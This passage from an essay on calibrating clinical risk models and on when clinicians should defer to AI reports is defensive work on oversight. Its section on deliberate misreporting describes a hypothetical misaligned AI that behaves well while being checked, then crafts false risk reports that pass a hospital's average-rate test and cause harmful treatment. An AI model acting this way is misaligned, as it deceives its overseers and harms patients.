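Deferring to the reported risks can lose more when there is a middle option. Suppose full treatment has a payoff of 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one, no treatment has the reverse, and a mild treatment has a payoff of 0.61 for everyone. At reported risks of 40% and 60%, the mild treatment looks best, because the better of the other two has an expected payoff of 0.6. At the true rates, giving the first group no treatment and the second full treatment would yield an average payoff of 0.8, so deferring loses 0.19 per patient. As the mild treatment's payoff falls towards 0.6, the loss approaches 0.2. A formula of Hu and Wu's shows that deferring can't lose more than this in any decision, so the calibration decision loss here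 is 0.2.

The expected calibration error in this example is also 0.2, but the two measures often differ. Hu and Wu prove that

(expected calibration error)² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × expected calibration error.

An average error of 5 points can therefore go with a calibration decision loss anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.1. Gopalan and Hu give examples of both extremes. In the high-loss example, every patient has a report of 50% and the true rate is 55%, so someone whose threshold is just above 50% makes the wrong choice for every patient. In the low-loss example, every report is again 5 points off, but the reports are spread evenly over almost the whole scale. Whatever the threshold, only about one patient in 20 ends up on the wrong side of it, and those patients are so close to it that the wrong choice lowers the payoff only slightly. An average error matters most to a hospital when many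 patients have reports near its threshold.

The calibration decision loss is difficult to estimate from patient records because a model can report risks to so many decimal places that no two patients have the same one. Anyone looking back could then "correct" each report to 0% or 100% according to what happened to that patient, and trusting the original reports would seem to have caused a large loss. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a perfectly calibrated model for which the estimated loss is at least 1/9, no matter how many patients there are.

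Research from 2025 avoids this problem by limiting which corrections count. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes cutoff calibration error, which measures errors over intervals of reported risk rather than at single values. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* shows that a finite sample is enough if corrections must preserve the order of the reports, so that a patient with a higher report never gets a lower corrected risk. This restriction is mild in medicine, since correcting any of the four forms of miscalibration described earlier preserves the order. The paper also proves that, given enough data, isotonic regression, a widely used way to fit such a correction, does almost as well as the best order-preserving correction for every decision at once.

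Bairaktari and colleagues allow every correction but round the reports first, so that many patients share each value. The clinician must then round the same way before acting. Halving the error in estimating their measure takes roughly four times as many patients, compared with eight times for an expected calibration error based on rounded reports. In their experiments, cutoff calibration error stopped tracking the real loss when the best correction changed the order of the reports, but their measure still tracked it.

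### Decision calibration

The calibration decision loss covers every possible decision, which is more than most hospitals need. A clinic that sees skin lesions may have only two or three options for each patient. Zhao and colleagues therefore define decision calibration relative to a chosen set of decisions. It requires the average payoff that a clinician calculates from the reports to equal the average payoff that patients get. This must hold for every decision in the set, whenever the clinician follows a rule that would be optimal for that decision or another in the set if the reports were correct.

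For a clinician whose decision is in the set, deferring does at least as well as any rule that would suit another decision in the set, which is a weaker form of "no regrets". The "no surprises" guarantee also still holds, which Zhao and colleagues stress because a hospital may learn its patients' outcomes late or never.

For a single decision, Kiyani and colleagues use a version that groups patients by the action their reports recommend. Within each group, the average report must match the share of patients who have the condition. With one condition and a threshold of 10%, this takes two comparisons, one for reports of 10% or more and one for lower reports. With seven diagnoses and three treatments, it takes three comparisons, each between the average reported probabilities and the actual shares of the seven diagnoses, whereas full calibration would take 8,008.

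Zhao and colleagues also give a method for recalibrating a model. It looks for the grouping of patients by recommended action that has the largest average errors, shifts the reported probabilities in each group by that group's average error, and repeats until little error remains. The amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with the number of actions and diagnoses.

They tested the method on images of skin lesions in seven diagnostic categories, using a neural network that was about 90% accurate. In an example where a hospital chooses whether to treat, the real losses were generally much greater than the reported probabilities implied, but the two almost matched after recalibration. They also tested 500 randomly drawn sets of payoffs for decisions with three actions. Recalibration brought expected losses closer to real losses but reduced the real losses only slightly, so the hospital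 would have gained mainly a better forecast of its results.

### The worst truth consistent with the guarantee

Zhao and colleagues compare deferring with a limited set of other rules, while Kiyani and colleagues compare it with every rule based on the reports, judging each rule by its worst-case payoff. Four equally large groups with reported risks of 2%, 6%, 12% and 30% can illustrate the three steps of Kiyani and colleagues' method. At the running example's threshold of 10%, deferring means treating the last two groups. If the reports are exactly right, this gains an average of 0.55 units per patient across all four groups.

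The first step is to list every set of true illness rates consistent with the guarantee. Suppose the hospital knows only that the average report, 12.5%, equals the overall share of ill patients. Any four true rates that average 12.5% are then possible. If they are 25%, 25%, 0% and 0%, deferring treats only healthy people and loses 0.5 units per patient.

The next step is to find the worst of these truths, which is the one under which a clinician who knew it would gain the least by choosing the best action for each group. Here it is a rate of 12.5% in all four groups, because telling the groups apart is then useless. The best a clinician can do is treat everyone, for a gain of 0.25 units per patient.

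The last step is to choose the best response to the worst-case probabilities, which here means treating everyone. Kiyani and colleagues prove that this procedure always gives the highest worst-case payoff. A cautious clinician therefore still acts as if a set of probabilities were true, but in general they are not the ones the model reported.

Now suppose the reports are decision calibrated. The average rate is then 4% across the two groups below the threshold and 21% across the two above it. The table compares three rules under both guarantees.

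| Rule | Payoff if the reports are exactly right | Worst case if only the overall average is right | Worst case under decision calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0.55 | −0.50 | 0.55 |
| Treat everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deferring now has the best worst-case payoff. Its payoff depends only on the share of treated patients who are ill, which decision calibration fixes at 21%. Deferring therefore gains 0.55 whatever the true probabilities are, provided they are consistent with decision calibration. If the reports are exactly right, which is one of the possibilities, no other rule gains more than 0.55, so no other rule can guarantee more.

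Stronger guarantees, up to full calibration, leave the rule unchanged. Once the reports pass the checks for the decision at hand, extra caution cannot improve the clinician's worst-case payoff. Kiyani and colleagues call this a sharp transition because the benefit of caution disappears at that point instead of shrinking gradually as the guarantees improve.

The objection that the answer depends on which outcome counts as zero also does not apply to this use of worst-case payoff. Changing the zero point in the earlier example subtracted 9q from the payoff of both actions. Decision calibration fixes the overall share of ill patients, so the average amount subtracted is the same under every possible truth and cannot change the ranking of the rules.

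The guarantee holds only for the thresholds at which it has been checked. Clinicians who gave thresholds from 5% to 40% for ovarian tumours would each need a separate check, although one model can pass them all. Passing a check approximately still limits the loss. If, for each recommended action, the average error multiplied by the share of patients who receive that recommendation is at most 1 percentage point, Kiyani and colleagues' bound applies. In the running example, the worst case for deferring is then at most 0.2 units per patient below that of the best rule.

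A common way to recalibrate a model is to sort its reports into bins and match the average report in each bin to the observed rate. If the hospital knows only that these averages match, the best worst-case rule is to act on the bin's average. For a bin that runs from 5% to 15% and averages 11%, this means treating everyone, including a patient with a report of 6%. Placing a bin boundary at the treatment threshold removes the conflict between the average and individual reports, because every report in a bin is then on the same side of the threshold as the bin's average.

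### What caution costs when nothing has shifted

Kiyani and colleagues tested their cautious rule on two non-medical data sets. The tasks were to choose how much capacity to provide for a bicycle rental scheme and how much to invest in housing, with three possible actions in each. The models were small neural networks, trained by a method that approximately ensures that the product of prediction and error averages zero, which is a weaker guarantee than decision calibration. The researchers measured average payoffs on ordinary test data, and then on outcomes they had altered to be as bad as possible for one rule or the other without violating the guarantee.

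| Data | Rule | Nothing shifted | Worst case for the cautious rule | Worst case for deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | Deferring | 0.474 | 0.402 | 0.393 |
| Bicycles | Cautious | 0.463 | 0.410 | 0.412 |
| Housing | Deferring | 0.216 | 0.160 | 0.155 |
| Housing | Cautious | 0.207 | 0.164 | 0.166 |

When nothing had shifted, caution lowered the payoff by about 2% for bicycles and 4% for housing. In the worst case for deferring, it raised the payoff by about 5% and 7%. Both effects are modest, and the worst cases are artificial. If the only possibilities were the ordinary data and the worst case for deferring, the worst case would need a probability of at least 37% for bicycles, or 45% for housing, for caution to do better on average. A hospital with no particular reason to expect a harmful shift would probably do better to defer, or to have the model recalibrated for its decision.

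The same approach applies to a hospital with more than one model. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) points out that several calibrated forecasts may be more informative together than any one of them, but their calibration alone may not determine the true rate for a given combination of reports. Suppose two calibrated models each report 8% for half the patients and 16% for the other half, and all four combinations are equally common. Among patients with two reports of 8%, the true rate could be anything from 0% to 16%. If it were 16%, the patients on whom the models disagree would all be healthy. With a threshold of 10%, the highest payoff that calibration guarantees the hospital is 0.3 units per patient, which it would get by deferring to one model and ignoring the other.

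### Average guarantees and guarantees for each group

A decision-calibrated model can still lead a hospital to harm a recognisable group of patients. Take the two groups above the threshold in the example, with reports of 12% and 30%, and suppose that their true rates are 5% and 37%:

| Reported risk | True rate | Payoff the report implies | Actual payoff of treating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5% | +0.2 | −0.5 |
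| 30% | 37% | +2.0 | +2.7 |
| Average | 21% | +1.1 | +1.1 |

The hospital treats both groups and gains 1.1 units per patient, as the reports implied. But treatment makes patients in the first group worse off on average, and treating only the second group would raise the average gain to 1.35. The reports here are too moderate. In Van Calster and Vickers's simulations, that error never made a model worse than the better of treating everyone and treating no one. The same holds here, since treating everyone also yields 1.1.

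This is consistent with Kiyani and colleagues' theorem. A hospital that knows only that the average is right cannot tell whether the first group's rate is 5% or 19%, and withholding treatment could be the greater mistake. If it has outcome data, it can expose this error by checking reports just above the threshold separately. Zhao and colleagues describe decision calibration as a guarantee from the model's supplier to the medical provider, who treats many patients and receives the average payoff. They warn against reading it as a promise to individual patients.

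Full calibration would rule out this example, because the actual rate among patients given a report of 12% would have to be 12%. It would not protect groups that the reports do not distinguish. In the first section, for example, 1,000 patients shared a calibrated report of 15%, but 100 of them had a medical history that put their rate at 6%.

The usual remedy is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced in 2018. It requires the reports to be calibrated within every subgroup on a chosen list, and the subgroups may overlap. If the list includes that medical history, the model can no longer report 15% for all 1,000 patients. It could report 6% for the 100 and 16% for the other 900, and deferring would then gain 540 units instead of 500.

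A model can satisfy ordinary calibration by giving everyone the average risk, a weakness that multicalibration also addresses. Gopalan and Hu explain that a model multicalibrated for a rich enough list of subgroups predicts about as well as the best model in a comparison class, for many payoffs at once.

The protection extends only to subgroups on the list, and each needs enough patients. In the Boston sepsis data, the same alert meant a higher risk for younger patients. Multicalibration by age would require a given reported risk to mean the same thing at every age, but the youngest group had too few sepsis cases to check each level of risk separately. When a model must distinguish several diagnoses, the complexity of the general construction in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) again grows exponentially with their number. Listing every type of patient would lead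 back to Dominitz and Manski's benchmark, which few clinics could apply.

A weaker guarantee could be enough for a hospital with one treatment decision. For each subgroup, the hospital could compare the average report with the true rate, separately for the patients it would treat if it deferred to the reports and those it would leave untreated. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics define 40 overlapping subgroups, so this would take 80 comparisons. If the average report matched the true rate in all of them, treating the recommended patients in each subgroup would not harm them on average. Errors could still cancel out within a subgroup, as they do between the reports of 12% and 30%.

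## When the AI may be misreporting on purpose

The checks in the previous section compare past reports with what happened to patients, so they protect future patients only if the AI keeps reporting in the same way. An AI with a goal of its own could report accurately while the hospital was checking and misreport afterwards. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) model a hospital that cannot tell whether its AI is aligned and serves the hospital's aim, or is misaligned and does as much harm as it can. To justify considering a misaligned AI, they cite documented cases of AI systems that deceived people, complied with their training only selectively, or exploited flaws in how developers scored them.

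### A false report that fits the known rate

The hospital knows what share of each patient group, such as an age band, needs a treatment, but not which patients need it. It can show the AI another attribute of each patient, such as a scan result, without knowing how that attribute relates to need.

Fudenberg and Liang first modelled a hospital that acts on the AI's report. For each value of the attribute, the AI reports the share of patients who need treatment, and the hospital treats those patients if the reported share is at least 50%. Each treated patient adds 1 to the payoff if they needed treatment and subtracts 1 if they didn't, while untreated patients count as 0. In the notation used so far, B = H = 1 and t = 50%. The hospital rejects any report whose average differs from the rate it knows.

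In the opening example, 40% of patients need treatment, and the attribute marks exactly those patients.

| Report | Stated need, marked patients | Stated need, unmarked patients | Average | Who gets treated | Payoff per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 0% | 40% | The marked 40% | +0.4 |
| False | 0% | 67% | 40% | The unmarked 60% | −0.6 |

The false report passes the hospital's test because two thirds of 60% is 40%. The hospital then treats everyone who does not need treatment and no one who does. Without the AI, it would have treated no one, because fewer than half of patients need treatment, and its payoff would have been 0.

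The test fails because the known average fixes only the total amount of need. A misaligned AI can overstate need for some patients and understate it for others, as long as the total comes out right. Checking decision calibration, described in the previous section, would detect this misreporting because it compares reports with outcomes among the patients recommended for treatment, but here the hospital has no outcomes to compare.

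The known average does limit overtreatment. The hospital treats a group of patients only if the AI states that at least half of them need treatment, so the share it treats can be at most twice the known rate. If 40% need treatment, a lie can lead the hospital to treat at most 80%.

### Showing the AI less

The hospital can protect itself by choosing which attributes the AI sees. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the attribute marks a share s of all patients, where s is at most 30%. The unmarked patients make up at least 70%, which is more than twice 30%, so no report that passes the test can lead the hospital to treat them. The AI's report can therefore affect treatment only for the marked patients. In the best case, all of them need treatment and an aligned AI reports this truthfully, for a payoff of +s. In the worst case, none of them needs it and a misaligned AI reports that they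 all do, for a payoff of −s.

A hospital willing to treat at most 10% of patients needlessly could therefore show the AI a feature that 10% of patients have. It could also show several rarer features, as long as no more than 10% of patients have at least one of them.

Fudenberg and Liang assume that the hospital gives a weight w to the worst case and 1 − w to the best. An attribute that marks a share s then scores

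(1 − w)s − ws = s(1 − 2w).

If w is below 1/2, the hospital should show the AI as much as it can, which is an attribute that marks the full 30%. The resulting payoffs, −0.3 and +0.3, are called the trust point. If w is above 1/2, the hospital should show the AI nothing and take its default action. Both payoffs are then 0, which is called the distrust point.

With 40% in need there is a third option, the hedge point:

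| Choice | Share marked | Worst case | Best case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge | Just under 20% | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 − 0.4w |
| Trust | 40% | −0.6 | +0.4 | 0.4 − w |

Trusting the AI scores higher than hedging when 0.4 − w is more than 0.2 − 0.4w, which is when w is below 1/3. Hedging scores higher than ignoring the AI when w is below 1/2. So the hospital should trust the AI if w is below 1/3, hedge if w is between 1/3 and 1/2, and ignore the AI if w is above 1/2.

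The hedge stops just short of 20% because a false report can get at most 80% of patients treated here. If the attribute marks 19% of patients, the other 81% are too many for a false report to get treated, and the worst-case payoff is −0.19. If it marks 21%, a false report can get the other 79% treated. In the worst case, that 79% includes all of the 60% who don't need treatment and only 19% who do, for a payoff of −0.41, more than double the loss when 19% are marked.

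For the same reason, an attribute that marks a share between 20% and 40% is a poor compromise. One that marks 30% has a worst case of −0.5 and a best case of +0.3. Choosing between the hedge and trust by a coin toss has the same best case but a better worst case, −0.4.

### Why rates between one third and two thirds differ

Let p be the share of a group that needs treatment. At the trust point, the attribute marks a share p of the group and leaves 1 − p unmarked. A false report can get the unmarked patients treated if 1 − p ≤ 2p, that is, if p is at least 1/3. When p is below 1/3, so few patients need treatment that the hospital would not believe a report recommending it for most of the group.

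The argument reverses when more than two thirds of patients need treatment. The hospital then treats everyone by default, and a misaligned AI does harm by getting it to withhold treatment. But the hospital knows that most patients need treatment, so it would not believe a report that most can go without it.

Between one third and two thirds, the known rate is too close to the 50% threshold to rule out either lie. For p between 1/3 and 1/2, moving from the hedge to trust raises the best case by 3p − 1 and lowers the worst case by p. The hospital should therefore trust the AI only if w is below

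(3p − 1)/(4p − 1).

This gives 1/3 when p is 40%, as above. When p is 35%, it gives only 1/8 because the hedge already secures most of the benefit.

A hospital with several groups of patients makes this choice for each. Fudenberg and Liang's example is ablation, a procedure that destroys the heart tissue responsible for an irregular heartbeat, in two groups where 65% and 52% of patients need it. The payoffs for each group follow from their formulas:

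| Need in the group | Default payoff | Hedge: worst / best | Trust: worst / best | Hedge once w exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.30 | 0.00 / 0.60 | −0.35 / 0.65 | 0.125 |
| 52% | 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.08 | −0.48 / 0.52 | 0.48 |

As w rises, the hospital hedges first in the group whose rate is further from 50%. In the 65% group, hedging lowers the best case by only 0.05 and raises the worst case by 0.35. In the 52% group, it lowers the best case by 0.44 and raises the worst case by 0.48, because the hospital can let the AI influence the treatment of at most 4% of patients before the larger lie becomes possible. When w passes 1/2, the hospital stops relying on the AI in every group.

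### Fixing how many patients to treat

In the June 2026 version of the paper, the hospital has a second defence. It decides in advance what share of each group to treat, and the AI chooses only which patients in each group receive treatment. A hospital can usually count how many people it has treated, even if it cannot judge whether each choice was right.

If 40% of patients need treatment, the hospital can fix the share it treats at 40%. An aligned AI then picks the patients who need treatment, which scores +0.4. A misaligned AI picks 40% who don't need it, which scores −0.4 instead of the earlier −0.6. The hedge point is no longer useful, and the hospital should rely on the AI whenever the weight w is below 1/2. At w = 0.4, relying on the AI scores 0.08, twice what the hedge scored when the hospital acted on the report.

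Fudenberg and Liang show that a hospital does at least as well by fixing the share of patients it treats as by letting the AI's report determine that share. The hospital could itself choose any share that a report would have led it to treat, and a misaligned AI would then have one less thing to manipulate. But even with a quota, if nothing restricts what the attribute can reveal, each extra unit of best-case payoff still lowers the worst-case payoff by one unit.

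That one-for-one exchange assumes that a needless treatment does as much harm as a correct one does good. Fudenberg and Liang also allow for unequal payoffs, which change the advice a great deal. In the running example, with B = 9 and H = 1, the default for a group in which 6% have the condition is to treat no one. If the hospital lets the AI choose 6% of the group for treatment, it gains 0.54 units per patient in the best case and loses 0.06 in the worst. Relying on the AI is then worthwhile unless w is above 0.9.

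The hospital needs more confidence in the AI when the default is to treat everyone, because a misaligned AI can withhold treatment from patients who would each lose 9 units without it. If 12% of the group have the condition, treating everyone gains 0.2 units per patient. Letting the AI choose which 12% to treat gives between −0.12 and +1.08 units per patient, which is better than the default only if w is below about 0.73. A hospital that wants to limit the harm from a misaligned AI should therefore first ask which mistake the AI could cause and how bad it would be.

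### Evidence that can settle only one side

A hospital can improve the tradeoff between the best and worst cases by limiting how much an attribute could reveal. Suppose it knows that, for every value of the attribute, the share of patients who need treatment lies between a lower and an upper limit. Fudenberg and Liang find that when fewer than half of a group need treatment, the upper limit should stay at 100% and only the lower limit should rise. In that case, the evidence shown to the AI should be able to prove that a patient needs treatment, but not that a patient doesn't.

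Their example is a group in which 4/9 of patients need treatment and the hospital gives the worst case a weight of 5/8. With no limits on the attribute, ignoring the AI is best. Now suppose the hospital finds an attribute for which the rate of need is never below 1/3, and fixes the share to be treated at 1/6:

| | Need among the treated sixth | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 100% | +1/6 |
| Worst case | 33% | −1/18 |

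The possible gain is three times the possible loss, and the weighted score is 1/36, which is better than ignoring the AI.

The asymmetry arises because the default in such a group is to treat no one, so the AI influences only who gets added. Evidence that could prove need helps an aligned AI find patients who are sure to benefit. Evidence that could prove the absence of need would let a misaligned AI find patients who are sure not to. With a lower limit of 1/3, even the worst possible choice includes one patient in three who benefits. The drawback is that raising the lower limit leaves fewer patients whom the attribute can single out as certain to need treatment, because the average must still come to 4/9. The best lower limit balances the two effects and equals

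1 − √[(1 − p)/(2w)],

with no limit needed when w is below (1 − p)/2, and no reliance on the AI when w is above 1/[2(1 − p)]. In groups where more than half need treatment, the default is to treat everyone and the AI influences who is left out. The evidence should then be able to prove that a patient does not need treatment, but not that a patient does.

The table applies these results to Fudenberg and Liang's three age groups.

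| Age group | Share in need | Show the AI anything if w is below | Limit the evidence if w is between | Ignore the AI if w is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 0.28 | 0.28 and 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 70% | 0.35 | 0.35 and 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.45 and 0.56 | 0.56 |

As w rises, the hospital again withdraws first from the groups furthest from the 50% threshold. The lower limit cannot exceed the group's average. In the oldest group, even the tightest limit lets the AI choose patients 90% of whom don't need treatment, so limiting the evidence offers little protection.

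It isn't obvious where a hospital would find such attributes. A doctor might believe that some patterns of irregular heartbeat are strong evidence for ablation and that none is decisive evidence against it, but the hospital has to be sure of these limits while knowing nothing else about how the attribute relates to need. A hospital with enough data to establish the limits could probably also use it to check the AI's reports. The advice is also hard to follow with a language model that reads a patient's whole record, since a free-text note can contain evidence of either kind. Fudenberg and Liang acknowledge that the limits in their model are abstract and suggest deriving them from the statistical properties of real attributes.

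### When the hospital knows what honest reports look like

A hospital that has used a model for some time knows more than Fudenberg and Liang assume. It may know how often an honest version of the model would report each level of risk, and be unsure only whether the reports it now receives are honest. Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study this case in *Robust Trust*. They assume that the AI reports truthfully with a known probability and may otherwise report anything. The user chooses the rule for acting on these reports that gives the highest expected payoff in the worst case.

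When there are only two actions and the clinician has no information of their own, the best rule is almost always either to follow the AI's report or to ignore it, because the report can affect the decision only by being above or below the treatment threshold.

In the previous section's example of four equally large groups, with true rates of 2%, 6%, 12% and 30%, deferring to an honest AI gains 0.55 units per patient and treating everyone gains 0.25. A dishonest AI does the most damage by reversing its advice, so that the hospital treats only the first two groups and loses 0.3. If a is the probability that the AI is honest, deferring is better when

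0.55a − 0.3(1 − a) > 0.25,

which means when a is above about 65%. Dworczak and Smolin prove that in problems of this kind the cutoff is never below 50%. It is higher when one default action is clearly better than the other, because the AI then has less to add.

The answer is more gradual when the clinician also has evidence of their own, which makes small differences in the report matter. The clinician should then accept moderate reports as they stand and replace extreme ones with the nearest end of a trusted range. Dworczak and Smolin work this out for a doctor deciding whether to order more tests. Half of the patients are ill, a missed case is as bad as a needless test, and honest reports are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, as are the probabilities the doctor would reach alone. Their formula gives these ranges:

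| Probability that the AI is honest | Reports to accept as they stand |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If there is a 90% chance that the AI is honest, the doctor should treat a report of 97% as if it were 76%. Extreme reports move the decision furthest, so a dishonest AI does the most harm with them, and they are more likely than moderate reports to be lies. Even if the chance of dishonesty is only 1%, the doctor should not be nearly certain on the AI's word alone. If missing a case is worse than ordering a needless test, the range of reports the doctor can trust moves upwards, and the doctor should be more sceptical of reassuring reports and less sceptical of alarming ones.

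The 50% minimum applies when the question is whether a patient has one particular condition. An AI that chooses among many diagnoses can be useful even if it is much less likely to be honest. Suppose ten diagnoses are equally likely and an honest AI always names the right one. Dishonest reports can cancel out this information only if the chance that the AI is dishonest is at least 90%. If the chance that it is honest is 20%, its diagnosis is right at least 20% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the minimum can fall to one divided by the number of possible conditions, if any extra information would improve the decision.

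### How far the assumptions hold

Few real systems are likely to be perfectly aligned with the hospital or perfectly opposed to it. Fudenberg and Liang note that an AI is misaligned whenever its objective differs from the hospital's, even without malice or deception, but they leave partial alignment to future work. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025) observe that people routinely delegate to others whose values differ from their own, and ask when imperfect alignment is good enough.

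A partly misaligned AI can do far less harm than a hostile one. Suppose an insurer's AI counts the harm of treatment double. In the running example, its threshold for treatment would be a true rate of about 18% instead of 10%, so it would understate the risk of patients in between. By the earlier formula for a wrong cutoff, each of those patients would lose at most about 0.8 units, and other patients would lose nothing. With a hostile AI, a patient with the condition could lose 9 units. However, the insurer's AI would be right about most patients, so a hospital might take longer to notice the problem.

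The misaligned AI in *Friend or Foe* also knows exactly how the attribute relates to need. The worst case assumes that this relationship is as unfavourable as possible, and the best case assumes that it is as favourable as possible. The weight w is not simply the probability that the AI is misaligned, because even an honest AI is no help if the attribute is useless. Fudenberg and Liang list separating uncertainty about alignment from uncertainty about the attribute as an open problem.

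Separating them does not always favour the AI. In the earlier example, where 40% need treatment and the hospital acts on the report, suppose the attribute is only moderately informative, so that 70% of marked patients and 20% of the rest need treatment. Acting on a true report now gains 0.16 instead of 0.4, and acting on a lie loses 0.36 instead of 0.6. If the only alternative is to ignore the AI, the hospital should act on the report when the probability of a lie is below 40% with the perfect attribute and below 31% with the weaker one. The threshold falls because the weaker attribute reduces the benefit by a larger proportion than the possible harm.

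The assumption that seems furthest from hospital practice is that the hospital decides once and never learns what happened. In the opening example, the AI falsely reports that 67% of the unmarked patients need treatment, when none does. If the report were true, the chance that none of the first five treated patients needed treatment would be about 0.4%. A hospital that found out whether each treated patient had needed treatment would detect a lie this large within days.

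Checking outcomes is much less effective against an AI that misreports rarely or waits until the checks stop. If a drug prevents a disease over many years, the hospital may also learn the outcomes too late. Fudenberg and Liang note that relying on the AI early would help show whether it is aligned, but could cause harm in the meantime. Dworczak and Smolin describe a model by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen in which the user tests an AI that cannot tell real tasks from test tasks. This would make it harder for the AI to behave well only when watched.

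### If the errors are accidental

An AI that fails by accident does not aim its errors at the patients they would hurt most. Suppose that, in the example with 40% in need, a faulty AI picks 40% of patients at random and reports that they all need treatment. Only 40% of those treated need it, so the hospital loses 0.08 per patient, compared with 0.6 if the AI had lied to do harm. Acting on the report is then better than ignoring it as long as the probability of such a failure is below about 83%, compared with 40% for the deliberate lie.

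If the AI's errors are accidental, there is also much less reason to withhold information from it. Fudenberg and Liang note that richer inputs generally improve an ordinary prediction model unless they cause statistical problems such as overfitting. With a misaligned AI, however, inputs that help it find the patients who need treatment also help it find those who do not. A hospital worried only about accidental error should usually give the model the relevant attributes and handle the remaining error with recalibration or the midpoint rule. Withholding an attribute for fear of sabotage may make the reports less accurate for some patients, as leaving out hypoxia did in the brain-injury study.

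An accident can cause the same errors as deliberate misreporting. For example, if a software update swaps the codes for "present" and "absent" in one field of the patient record, the model may recommend treatment for exactly the wrong patients. Fixing the share of patients treated would limit the damage in either case, and so would checking the first few outcomes. If the hospital knows the rate of need, these two safeguards only slightly reduce the benefit patients get from an honest model. Restricting the evidence reduces that benefit more, because the model has less information to base its recommendations on. It makes sense mainly where the hospital has a specific reason to suspect the AI's objective and cannot check outcomes in time.

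## Combining the report with the clinician's own information

An honest, well-calibrated AI can still lack information that the clinician has. Suppose it reports a risk of 15% for a group of patients, and 15% of them do have the condition. At the bedside, the clinician finds that 40% of them show a sign the AI has no data on. The risk is 30% for patients with the sign and 5% for those without it. With a threshold of 10%, and B = 9 and H = 1 as before, the clinician can do better than defer:

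| Rule | Who gets treated | Average payoff per patient in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to the report | Everyone | 0.5 |
| Treat on the sign | The 40% with the sign | 0.8 |

Treating a patient without the sign loses 0.5 units on average, and these patients make up 60% of the group, which accounts for the difference of 0.3.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, therefore separate two kinds of user. If the user knows nothing relevant that the model lacks, a calibrated probability is a safe basis for a decision. They expect full automation to give the best decisions in that case, because studies since the 1950s have found that statistical models tend to outperform people who have the same information. If the user does have extra information, calibration no longer ensures that trusting the probability is best. The loss from trusting it is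 largest when the user's information fully determines the outcome and the model's data have no predictive value. In the running example, that loss reaches 0.9 units per patient when the report is 10%, because treating everyone gains nothing on average, while a clinician who could tell exactly who was ill would gain 9 units for each of the 10% who are.

Hullman and colleagues add that organisations have had few ways to find out which kind of user they have. Many people assume that a doctor who meets the patient learns something useful.

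### Counting the same evidence twice

Raising the probability from 15% to 30% after seeing the sign is right only if the report does not already account for the sign. In the example, 80% of ill patients and 33% of healthy ones have the sign, so its presence multiplies the odds of illness by about 2.4 and its absence multiplies them by about 0.3.

Now suppose the AI's estimate already accounts for the sign, using a nurse's note. A patient with the sign and a report of 5% then has a true risk of 5%. A clinician who multiplies the odds by 2.4 again gets 11%, treats the patient and loses 0.5 units on average. A patient without the sign and with a report of 15% has a true risk of 15%, but a clinician who adjusts again gets 5% and withholds a treatment that would gain 0.5 units on average. Counting the sign twice leads to the wrong decision for any report between about 4.4% and 10% when the sign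 is present, and between 10% and about 27% when it is absent.

Partial overlap is probably more common. The AI may not have the sign in its data but may have a blood test that is usually abnormal in the same patients. The right adjustment is then smaller than the sign's usual weight. The clinician needs the rate of illness among patients who share both the report and the sign. A hospital with enough records can calculate this rate directly, which accounts for any overlap even if nobody knows which data the AI used. Hullman and colleagues describe a general version of this approach, a combined prediction that is calibrated for every pairing of the clinician's prediction with the AI's.

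Without such counts, the clinician can treat the overlap as a source of error and apply the midpoint rule. For a patient without the sign whose reported risk is 15%, the true risk is 15% if the AI fully accounted for the sign's absence and 5% if it did not account for it at all. The midpoint is exactly 10%, so both actions have the same maximum regret, and it would be worth finding out what information the AI had used.

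### What full deference requires

Philosophers have asked what it takes to trust a source so completely that one would let it make any decision. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, consider a person with known probabilities and a source whose probabilities the person has yet to learn. The person *values* the source if, for every decision problem, they expect acting on the source's probabilities to do at least as well as any option they could pick themselves. The person *totally trusts* the source if, for every quantity X and every number k,

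the person's estimate of X, given that the source's estimate of X is at least k, is itself at least k.

The theorem is that a person totally trusts a source if and only if they value it. Both conditions hold exactly when the person expects the source's estimates to be at least as accurate as their own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

For a single disease, total trust requires two conditions to hold at every risk threshold. At 10%, for example, the clinician must expect at least 10% of the patients the AI rates at 10% risk or higher to be ill, and at most 10% of those it rates at 10% or lower. At any one threshold, these are essentially Hoessly's conditions for following a model to be no worse than treating no one or treating everyone.

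This requirement fails at a threshold of 10% for a clinician who has found the sign absent, because the AI reports 15% but the clinician expects only 5% of such patients to be ill. Before the examination, the same clinician could reasonably have let the AI decide.

The theorem covers all decisions, but an AI that reports the risk of one disease is at best an expert on that disease. Dorst and colleagues prove that, for trust limited to one question, valuing a source implies totally trusting it, but they only conjecture the converse. The converse does hold for a choice between treating and not treating, by Hoessly's argument.

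An older principle, Reflection, requires a person to adopt the source's probability exactly. For a single disease, this means believing that the AI is calibrated for the patient in question. Dorst and colleagues reject Reflection as a general account of deference because, unlike total trust, it rules out deferring to a source that is unsure of its own expertise.

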